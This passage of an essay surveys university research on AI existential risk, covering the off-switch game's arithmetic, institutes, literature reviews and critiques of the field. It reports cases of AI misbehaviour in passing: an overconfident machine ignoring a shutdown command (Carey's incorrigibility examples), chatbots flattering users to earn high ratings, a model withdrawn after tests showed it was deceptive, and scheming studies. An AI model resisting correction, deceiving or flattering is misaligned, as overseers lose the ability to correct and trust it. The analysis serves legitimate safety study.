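In the game, the person has a reason to teach, perhaps by demonstrating a task more slowly than usual, and the machine has a reason to ask questions. *What is the Center for Human Compatible AI (CHAI)?*, a short introduction for newcomers, gives supporters' main conclusion from the game, which is that the machine will defer to people and be "corrigible" (accept correction) because it is uncertain.

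### Why an uncertain machine leaves the switch alone

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell tested this conclusion in "The Off-Switch Game". Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the paper's first version to 24 November 2016.

Suppose that a machine is considering an action that would be worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The person knows which, but the machine does not. It has three options:

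- It can act at once, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide. A person who judges correctly allows the good action and switches the machine off before the bad one, so this is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring beats acting by 3, the average loss that the person's veto prevents. The machine leaves the switch alone because that produces the best result for the person, not because a programmer told it to obey. For Bostrom's paperclip machine, being switched off only meant losing paperclips, but here it is useful information because it means the action would have done harm.

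Suppose, however, that the person misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and contributes 7(1 − *e*) to the average. The bad one goes ahead with probability *e* and contributes −3*e*. The total is 7 − 10*e*, which is more than 4 only when *e* is below 0.3.

The limit of 0.3 is the chance that the machine would be wrong if it simply went ahead. If the action is good with probability *p* and the person is wrong with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is therefore better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the action is bad.

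| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring beats acting if the person's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | below 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never |

A machine that is certain it is right has no incentive to defer to a human, because a perfect judge adds nothing and an imperfect one only makes things worse. Ordinary people make mistakes, so the machine loses its incentive to defer to them well before it is certain. If it is 99 per cent sure it is right, it will ignore anyone it expects to be wrong more than one time in a hundred.

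### Objections to the assistance game

The obvious worry is that the longer the machine watches people, the surer it becomes of what they want and the less reason it has to listen to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has called this the problem of "fully updated deference". Supporters can reply that a machine which has learned people's preferences correctly ought to act on them. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) takes this further, saying that corrigibility would not be a pressing concern for a perfectly designed system and that, at some limit, it is not clear that people would need to oversee it at all.

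That offers little reassurance if the machine is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), constructed small examples in which a designer's error about the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch example, suppose that the probability of the action being good is 0.7, but a programming error makes the machine estimate it at 0.99, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring would be worth 6.5 on average, but the machine calculates that acting is better and goes ahead, which is worth only 4 on average. It cannot notice the mistake because it treats the person's objections as more likely to be wrong than its own judgement.

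So the designer still has to choose the machine's initial beliefs about what people might want, and choose them well. This is easier than writing down a perfect objective, because the beliefs only have to assign a reasonable probability to what people actually want. But it is the same kind of task, and a designer who forgets that people dislike noise could leave that out of the initial beliefs, just as they could leave it out of a fixed objective.

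Russell now says perfect alignment is unattainable. InternetUA reports that he told The Information he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and regrets it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want. His view fits the assistance game, in which the machine should never be sure what we want. It also means somebody has to stop the machine from becoming too sure, and the game has no rule for doing so.

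The off-switch example also involves only one person, who might want something terrible for everyone else. Russell told ERR Novaator that a machine should serve the interests of all humanity rather than just its user's. But people disagree, and letting one person veto an action may harm another. Dean and colleagues say that this approach "sidesteps" a difficult argument about which human values are at stake, because it infers them from behaviour. Behaviour is an imperfect guide, since someone who keeps checking a phone at two in the morning may not want a machine to help with it. Some of these critics were at Berkeley themselves. Gilbert worked at CHAI, and two of the other authors were in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

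### More people and more machines

Research on many people and many machines also came partly from CHAI. In June 2020 Andrew Critch, of the centre, and David Krueger, of the Mila institute in Montréal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda that connects existing branches of computer science to the risk of human extinction. They group its 29 research directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. Twelve concern one person who delegates a task to one system, as in the off-switch example, and the others involve several systems, several people or both. Within each group they examine whether people can understand the systems, give them instructions and, if necessary, control them.

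Critch and Krueger argue that AI could cause human extinction without ever matching human intelligence or reasoning about everything a person can. Their scenarios include competing developers who cut corners on safety, machines that displace people economically, and people who become too dependent on machines to cope without them. An assistance game would not obviously prevent any of these, because every machine could serve its own user faithfully while the combined result was disastrous.

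The agenda also considers how each line of research could do harm, which was unusual. Critch and Krueger quote a group of computing researchers who compared their field's habit of describing only benefits to doctors writing about a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They remark that excluding everything with possible bad side effects would have left "a very empty document".

Critch and Krueger write in their preface that they know of no technical research agenda that explicitly discusses existential risk from AI at length. This is surprising, because their own list of related work includes *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* from 2014. But it suggests that four years after CHAI opened, computer scientists were still reluctant to write about extinction. Critch and Krueger mention science fiction as one deterrent. They also point out that most of the relevant work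 applies to smaller problems too, so researchers tend to use those to explain it. Berkeley's approach encourages this habit, which makes the work publishable but also makes it hard to tell how much of it is about the original concern.

### How well the idea fits language models

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The assistance game was designed for a machine that keeps explicit probabilities about what people want and calculates which action is best. In a language model, neither the probabilities nor the calculation is in a form that engineers can easily read or set. Russell's progress report describes such models as "not designed in the traditional sense" and as performing their tasks according to unknown principles.

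Companies train the models further using ratings of their answers by people or by other AI systems. This resembles learning preferences from behaviour, but the model is trained to earn high ratings, which makes the ratings the kind of fixed objective that Russell warns against. He told ERR Novaator that this is why chatbots flatter users and tell them what they want to hear, even when it is false. He thinks a machine that was never quite sure of its objective would avoid the problem. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it remains untested in the systems where it matters most, because nobody has built a general system around the assistance game that can compete with a language model.

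A language model may still ask permission before it deletes a file, which looks like the deference in the off-switch game. But the model asks because of its training, so engineers have to test whether it will keep asking in new situations. The machine in the game defers because of a calculation, which anyone can use to work out when it will stop deferring.

CHAI's most striking evidence against relying on such tests comes from the board game Go. Researchers from the centre and elsewhere found a simple strategy that no person would fall for, but that beats Go programs far stronger than any human player. The result shows that excellent performance can hide a gross weakness, but not that a machine built on other principles would be free of such weaknesses or could play as well.

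Russell doubts that the problem can be patched. In his New Delhi talk, reported by Mint, he called training language models on huge amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". He would like researchers to revisit older methods. He told ERR Novaator that engineers today are training circuits, although the field gave up wiring circuits by hand as soon as it had programming languages. They train circuits because circuits improve gradually, whereas a small change to a program usually breaks it. He suggests inventing programming languages without this fragility, and says that universities exist to work on such fundamental problems, while companies hurry to release the next product.

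This is a good argument for doing the research in universities, where few academics have access to frontier models anyway, but it is less convincing as a plan for avoiding disaster. If companies reach superintelligence with language models first, a better design will arrive too late, and teaching it in a textbook won't oblige anyone to use it. Russell seems to recognise this, as he wants governments to require safety certificates for AI models before release, as they do for airliners. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive. Russell commented, "I think it's about time", in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

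### Other departments and public money

Since 2016 the subject has spread well beyond Berkeley. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) records a talk hosted in September 2025 by the AI and Human Objectives Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin, where Carlsmith was one of the first speakers in a series. That autumn the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research with money from governments, companies and charities.

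In the United States, the National Science Foundation started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with about $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. In Britain, King's College London and Imperial College London have run a publicly funded doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI since 2019. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University received S$50 million of public money in 2022 for a centre on trustworthy digital technology, which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Much of this money pays for work on the reliability of present-day systems, so these figures overstate what governments spend on research into loss of control.

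CHAI received little government money in its early years. In 2016 Russell applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy made its own grant without waiting for the answer because such NSF grants are very competitive. The centre held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, when 51 people spent a weekend in Berkeley drawing up a research agenda for provably safe AI. That month Russell also spoke in Haifa at the launch of an AI safety research community in Israel. In his May 2023 report, Russell still described the centre as supported by gifts from independent donors.

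## The case for institutes that study all the effects of AI together

Badly specified objectives cause only some of the harm that AI can do. A hiring program can do exactly what its buyer wants and still treat applicants unfairly, and a government can track its opponents with a face-recognition system that works as designed. Some universities have therefore set up institutes to study bias, work, privacy and political power alongside loss of control. The main argument for this approach is that people's choices about today's machines limit what they can do about later ones.

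### Why early choices might matter

Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed both the Oxford and Cambridge centres, made this case in a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* describes two camps, one worried about issues such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other about issues such as superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division a mistake.

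The argument depends on path dependence, which means that earlier decisions make some later ones easier and others much harder. If a government requires outside auditors to inspect the programs that decide who gets a loan, it will need trained inspectors, legal powers to see inside a company and penalties for firms that refuse. These would take years to create from nothing, and all of them would be useful if companies later built systems that might resist shutdown. People could also lose control gradually, without ever deciding to give it up, if hospitals, banks and ministries spent those years replacing their staff with systems nobody can inspect. By the time someone wanted to switch one off, there might be nobody left who could do the work without it.

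This argument is more convincing for institutions than for technical methods. An auditor who finds that a loan program favours one group learns nothing about whether a far more capable machine is behaving well only because people are testing it. Nobody can tell from path dependence which early choices matter, and a rule that works for loans could set a bad precedent for superintelligence. Even if the argument is right, it only shows that the two camps should talk to each other, which they could do from separate institutes.

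The main objection to a broad institute is that other work can crowd out superintelligence, the gravest question. An institute has a limited number of posts. Researchers who study biased algorithms have data to analyse and victims to interview, and can expect to publish within a year or two, whereas those who study superintelligence have no example to observe. A director who needs publications and grants will tend to appoint someone who studies bias, even if he or she thinks superintelligence is more important. This pressure had already led the Oxford institute to take on human enhancement projects to pay its bills. At a broad institute, work on superintelligence could end without anyone deciding to drop it or noticing that it had stopped.

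### Cambridge's broader centre

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew out of the Cambridge risk centre, with Price as academic director and Cave as executive director. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded it £10 million over ten years, more than five times the risk centre's first large grant. The Trust was offering grants of this size for new centres in any subject, and one of the others went to forensic science, so the award is weak evidence that funders prefer a broad programme on AI to one on extinction.

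The centre opened in October 2016. Stephen Hawking told the audience that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". Its early research covered how to give machines acceptable values, which was close to Russell's work at Berkeley. It also covered whether people can understand an algorithm's decisions, and the stories that different cultures tell about intelligent machines.

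In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director. It brought together the Leverhulme centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a newer Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. This put people from both camps in one institute, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended. It also meant that the risk centre could be crowded out, because it now shared an institute with people who had different priorities.

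### Stanford's changing list of dangers

Stanford has studied AI in this broad way for longer, and its publications give some idea of whether crowding out happens. In December 2014 it announced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary paid for. A new panel of experts is supposed to report on AI every five years for a century.

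Horvitz wrote a memo proposing topics for the study, including loss of control, the risk that concerned Price. He described the fear that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences that do not act as people wish. He asked whether this was possible, how it might happen, and what research could help people understand or prevent an intelligence explosion.

The first panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016. Its members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They had chosen to study subjects such as transport, health care and schools in a typical North American city up to 2030, so they were unlikely to say much about superintelligence. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Price, because he never claimed that the threat was imminent.

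In 2021 a panel under Michael Littman listed the most pressing dangers of AI as excessive faith in technical solutions, the use of statistics to make decisions about justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Loss of control was no longer on the list. This is what one would expect if the objection were right, but the panel may simply have judged the other dangers more urgent. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how much time its members spent on loss of control.

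Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2019, had a different emphasis from the start. Its first directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, wanted AI to augment people rather than replace them, and its stated mission was to improve "the human condition" through research, education and policy. Superintelligence was not part of that mission. In December 2025 James Landay, by then a co-director, predicted of 2026, "There will be no AGI this year." His forecast covered only that year and did not address what the institute should do if AGI arrives later.

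### What peer-reviewed safety papers cover

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out which risks AI safety researchers work on. They searched two large databases and found 2,666 papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found another 117 by tracing papers related to 11 influential works. They then rejected papers that gave no safety motivation, had little to do with AI or applied only to one narrow use.

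They sorted the risks into eight types. The table lists these from most to least common, with an example of the work in each.

| Type of risk | Example of research |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on |
| Lack of monitoring | Testing whether a visual explanation of a model's decision can be trusted |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget particular data |
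| Lack of control enforcement | Using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Letting a machine learn by trial and error without accidents |
| Adversarial attacks | Resisting inputs that someone has altered to fool a model |
| Non-stationary distributions | Coping with conditions that differ from those in training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing machines that accept correction, or studying ones that can rewrite their own code |

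Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They would like the field to stop treating existential risk as its main subject, because that emphasis can drive away researchers who care about safety but not about extinction, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who reject the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. The last reason is a good one for anyone worried about superintelligence, who would presumably want those measures in place whatever the regulators' motives.

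But the table also supports the objection to a broad remit. The work closest to the "Pandora's box" concern is in the last row. If an institute hired researchers in proportion to this literature, very few would study how to correct or shut down a superintelligence.

However, the ranking partly reflects how the search was done. Statisticians routinely call a method "robust" if it copes with noisy data, so a search for that word was bound to find many papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and everything on the online forums where people discuss superintelligence, and they stopped searching on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Their review shows that little work on loss of control had reached peer-reviewed publications by then under the usual safety terms, but it doesn't measure how much work existed in total.

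### How far apart the two camps are

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for bringing the camps together assumes that they are apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed papers with only safety keywords as safety and papers with only ethics keywords as ethics. Fewer than one paper in ten had both.

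They then classified authors in the same way and counted collaborations among the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but this is because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them and only once in the total. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two:

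- For safety, 47 out of 47 + 17 is about 73 per cent.
- For ethics, 36 out of 36 + 17 is about 68 per cent.
- Overall, 47 + 36 out of 100 is 83 per cent.

If the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, about 51 of the 100 collaborations would still have been within one camp. The actual figure was 83 per cent, so the division is real but smaller than that figure alone would make it seem.

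This calculation has no category for people who belong to both camps. Yet by Roytburg and Miller's own classification, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords in their work. The calculation seems either to leave these people out or to assign each of them to one side. Either way, the headline figure makes the field look more divided than it would if they had their own category.

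The study also uses "safety" to mean much more than work on superintelligence, and it covers only conferences, where philosophers and lawyers rarely publish. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks that had shuffled labels or rewired connections, which rules out chance as the explanation for the gap. The comparison doesn't show that the gap is unusually wide, because specialists in most subjects write mainly with others in their own field.

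Few researchers connect the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, fewer than one in eleven of those in the network, the share of collaborations between the camps fell from about 17 per cent to 9 per cent. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links. An institute that gave a few such people permanent posts might therefore do more to bring the camps together than one that housed a large group from each camp in the same building.

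An institute that brought ethics and safety researchers together could work on better ways of explaining what a model does, which both groups need. Ethics researchers want the people affected by a decision to understand how a machine reached it, and safety researchers want to see inside a model in case it is deceiving them. But Roytburg and Miller think deeper disagreements keep the two groups apart. Many ethics researchers regard worry about extinction as a distraction from present harm, while engineers complain that they can't tell from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model.

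### The Alan Turing Institute's warning

Broad institutes can also take up the "Pandora's box" concern. The Alan Turing Institute, which five British universities founded with government money in 2015 to study data science, has worked on subjects ranging from health to the environment. On 23 September 2026 it published a report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the report is titled *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward* and lists five priority threats: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse.

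The researchers wrote that there was a "realistic possibility" of superintelligent systems within five years. NDTV reported this as a realistic possibility that people might lose control of such machines in that time, which is a stronger claim. The phrase is also vague. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a probability of roughly 40 to 50 per cent, but in ordinary English it could mean 5 per cent. According to Qazinform, the researchers also claimed a "broad consensus" that catastrophic AI risk is a realistic possibility. People who agree on that can still disagree greatly about how likely a catastrophe is.

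The report is more original on how people might lose control. In a passage that NDTV quotes, the researchers place the critical threshold at the point where keeping human authority means accepting "slower decisions or lower measured task performance". A hospital manager or an army officer could reach that point with a machine well short of superintelligence. If a program is faster than people and usually right, human checks seem to waste time, and an organisation with competitors will be tempted to remove them. The researchers think human control is meaningful only if the people in charge can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. An organisation that has dismissed everyone capable of doing those things can't easily get them back, which is another example of path dependence.

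The researchers also warn, Qazinform reports, that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor rather than proven engineering. Scientists have not yet established whether deployed systems can be shut down safely, or what evidence would prove it. The researchers want to verify whole systems, including the people and organisations around a model, and they call for binding rules and international testing. A single department could do little of this work.

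The Russian news site Vesti reported that the institute's head, George Williamson, said humanity's long-term future deserves attention, but that technology companies should not lead the discussion alone or base it on the most extreme scenarios. He thought people already knew enough about many serious risks to act.

The Turing had its own reasons to show that it was useful. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Think Digital Partners, October 2025) reported that the institute's chief executive, chief technology officer and three directors had left in recent months, and that the Charity Commission was investigating it. A later review by UKRI, its public funder, called for significant change. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* set out the aim of serving Britain's needs in "national resilience, security and defence" and required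 a new plan by September 2026, the month the report appeared. The institute now intends to start a large research programme on the security risks of transformative AI. An institute that needs a new purpose has an incentive to find the risks serious, though that does not make the warning wrong.

University College Dublin also launched an AI initiative in 2026, but its announced purposes are mainly adoption, policy and trustworthy use. Such work could give Ireland some of the inspectors and rules that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument calls for. But helping organisations adopt AI also makes them more dependent on it, so it would matter a great deal whether the university's researchers ask how those organisations could stop using it.

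## The case against lending the concern academic authority

Oxford's institute, Berkeley's computer scientists and Cambridge's Leverhulme centre disagree about how to study uncontrolled superintelligence, but they all give the subject a university's backing. Price wanted that respectability, but his critics think it makes a weak idea look strong. They make four independent claims: that the risk is too speculative to research, that it draws attention away from harms already happening, that talk of it serves the companies building AI, and that it comes from a narrow movement with poor standards of evidence.

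The dispute peaked in mid-2023. In May, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post ran Nitasha Tiku's report on how the concern had spread through American universities, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

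### Too speculative to research

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors' contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "serious discussion about actual risks". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the same university as Bostrom, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

The critics can be insulting, but they have a fair complaint about evidence. The case for catastrophe requires five steps: someone builds a superintelligence, it plans relentlessly, its goal is slightly wrong, its makers don't notice in time, and nobody can stop it. If each step has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe by this route is about 0.33. If each has a probability of 0.2, it is about 0.0003. In 2023 nobody had observations that could settle which of these figures, a thousandfold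 apart, was nearer the truth. A professor who announces either one is reporting a personal judgement, but the public may well take it for a measurement.

The complaint works well against forecasts but is less convincing against research in general, because people can study one step without knowing the probability of the whole chain. For example, anyone can check the algebra of the off-switch game, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

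Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a more developed view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so their view allows that AI could transform society. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, lists the theses it disputes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress has strict limits, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can control AI systems adequately without solving alignment.

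If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions will adopt AI slowly, there will be no "Pandora's box" moment. Society would meet the dangers one at a time and could repair its mistakes, as people did when they learned to insulate wires. If they are wrong, society has to take precautions before the dangers appear. Universities can investigate part of this question by measuring how quickly hospitals, banks and armies hand decisions to machines. That would be research on the concern even if it found no reason to worry.

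### Attention taken from present harms

In 2018 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. According to the Washington Post, he found that some cared more about machines becoming as clever as people and destroying humanity.

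Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told the newspaper that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics point to programs that discriminate against some mortgage applicants and to models trained on artists' work without payment. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar criticism from academic ethicists. Roytburg and Miller call the result such critics fear "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with dangers that may never arrive.

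The argument is strongest where a resource really is scarce. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and each one on extinction leaves one fewer for mortgages. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundaries of a discipline also affect whom the public regards as an expert. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe, a politician seeking safety advice may never meet a specialist in discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, and judge each on its merits.

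A spokesman for Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on extinction, replied in the same newspaper report that both kinds of harm have the same cause, a system that fails to behave as its programmers intended. That is wrong when a hiring program discriminates as its buyer wished. Brauner and Chan argue more convincingly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. But they can't guarantee this for every project, and somebody still has to decide which concern is heard first.

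The critics also need to show what donors would have funded otherwise. A donor who pays for research on extinction might instead have paid for research on biased algorithms, or for something unrelated to AI.

### A convenient warning for companies

*Nature*'s editors thought the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. If the danger lies in the future, regulators may not regulate what the industry does now. If only a few firms understand the danger, governments will ask those firms for advice.

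Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then say that they must build it quickly, before somebody less careful does. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, challenges such leaders to shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments if they think their current or next systems could kill everyone.

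A company head could answer that closing one firm would leave the field to its rivals. This answer may be sincere, but an insincere head would say the same thing, so outsiders learn little from it. The professors who signed did not face this choice because they had no data centres to close.

Some evidence also suggests that talk of danger is bad for business. The Washington Post reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is among those who complain that such fears will hold the technology back. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If danger sold the product, the company would presumably be keener to publish claims about it. Firms probably like vague warnings about the future but dislike specific findings about what they sell now.

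A claim that benefits AI companies can still be true, and neither Wiener nor Price had an AI company when they raised the concern in 1960 and 2012. The commercial motive is a good reason to distrust what companies say about superintelligence, and therefore a reason for people without shares in them to investigate the subject. It would be a reason for universities to stay away only if their researchers depended on the same companies for money, jobs or access.

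### A narrow movement with its own standards

Gebru and Torres make a more radical criticism, directed first at the people who want to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask in their paper how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good by comparing the expected results of different actions) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future). They trace the values behind the goal to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, whose members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

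Some of the history supports this case. Bostrom helped found organised transhumanism before he founded the Oxford institute. In January 2023 a decades-old message surfaced in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur. He apologised for the slur, and a Stanford student group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*.

But an argument's origins don't determine whether it is sound. Turing and Wiener published their warnings long before effective altruism existed, and people can follow the reasoning about paperclips without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers stop trying to build an all-purpose machine and work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. If all researchers followed this advice, they would not build the superintelligence that Price feared.

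In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the movement's values from within, as Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at Cambridge's risk centre. They say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being. They note that Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe would include a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress, as well as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people would agree with that, and in one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs.

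These values greatly affect the arithmetic. By one low estimate, 10¹⁶ people could still live on earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction is worth 8,000 lives. That is still a very good reason to do some research, and it doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed theory about future people. The figure of 10¹⁰ lives could justify sacrificing almost anything in the present, which is why Cremer and Kemp worry about the "exceptional actions" it might excuse.

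*Democratising Risk* calls the study of global catastrophes vital, but argues for separating the study of human extinction from theories about the value of the distant future, and for giving the public a say in what counts as a disaster. In a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, partly through disagreements over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is only her account, but if young researchers fear their funders, the field is likely to get less criticism than it needs.

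The movement may be less uniform than it was. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history that Torres co-wrote, divides the study of existential risk into several "waves" with different definitions, values and methods. The transhumanist wave came early.

Critics also object to the field's standards of evidence. Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton's centre for information technology policy, and her colleagues took an anthropological approach to studying the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe overlapping groups that have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to argue that the community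 relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their checks so that outsiders can challenge their work.

Edwards told the Washington Post that authors on the forums revise their texts after comments, much as in peer review, but that specialists never vet the ideas. He called this "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Researchers may have relied on the forums partly because they lacked other venues. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI safety had no independent conference, although larger conferences ran workshops on it. Fairness researchers had held their own conference since 2017.

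Transformer found that the AI Alignment Forum admits people who have won the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This criticism deserves some weight because the outlet's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing another aim, with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago. The scheming studies come mostly from a small, overlapping group who already expect superintelligence soon and can easily read too much into what they see, as the ape researchers did.

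The critics' best point is that ideas about superintelligence have escaped expert scrutiny, but this doesn't lead to their conclusion, because a university is a good place to provide that scrutiny. The danger is that a university will lend its name to these ideas without scrutinizing them. The student who founded Stanford's AI alignment group in 2022 planned to concentrate on students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", yet the group's student-led seminar counted for course credit.

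### Price's reply

Price answered the editors of *Nature* with a principle he summed up as "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attacks, and accept a lot of false alarms, because missing a real one is so much worse.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and managers overruled them. The managers' target for the risk of disaster was one in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

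Price wants a much stricter standard for a danger to eight billion people, and he takes commercial aviation as a guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. Three serious accidents a year works out to one for every 12 million flights, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

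The two sides of the debate therefore have different burdens of proof. Someone who says superintelligence deserves study only has to show that the risk is above one in 10 million, while someone who wants to dismiss it has to show that the risk is below that. Price doubts that a journal's editors had the expertise to show the latter. He takes no side on how large the risk is, and admits that the sceptics include major figures.

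This is a strong answer to the claim that the risk is too speculative. Even on the gloomier view of the evidence, the five-step chain had a probability of 0.0003, which is 3,000 times Price's threshold. For the chain to fall below that threshold, every step would need a probability of less than about 0.04. A critic might well believe the probabilities are that low, but would have to defend that view.

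### What the bar leaves out

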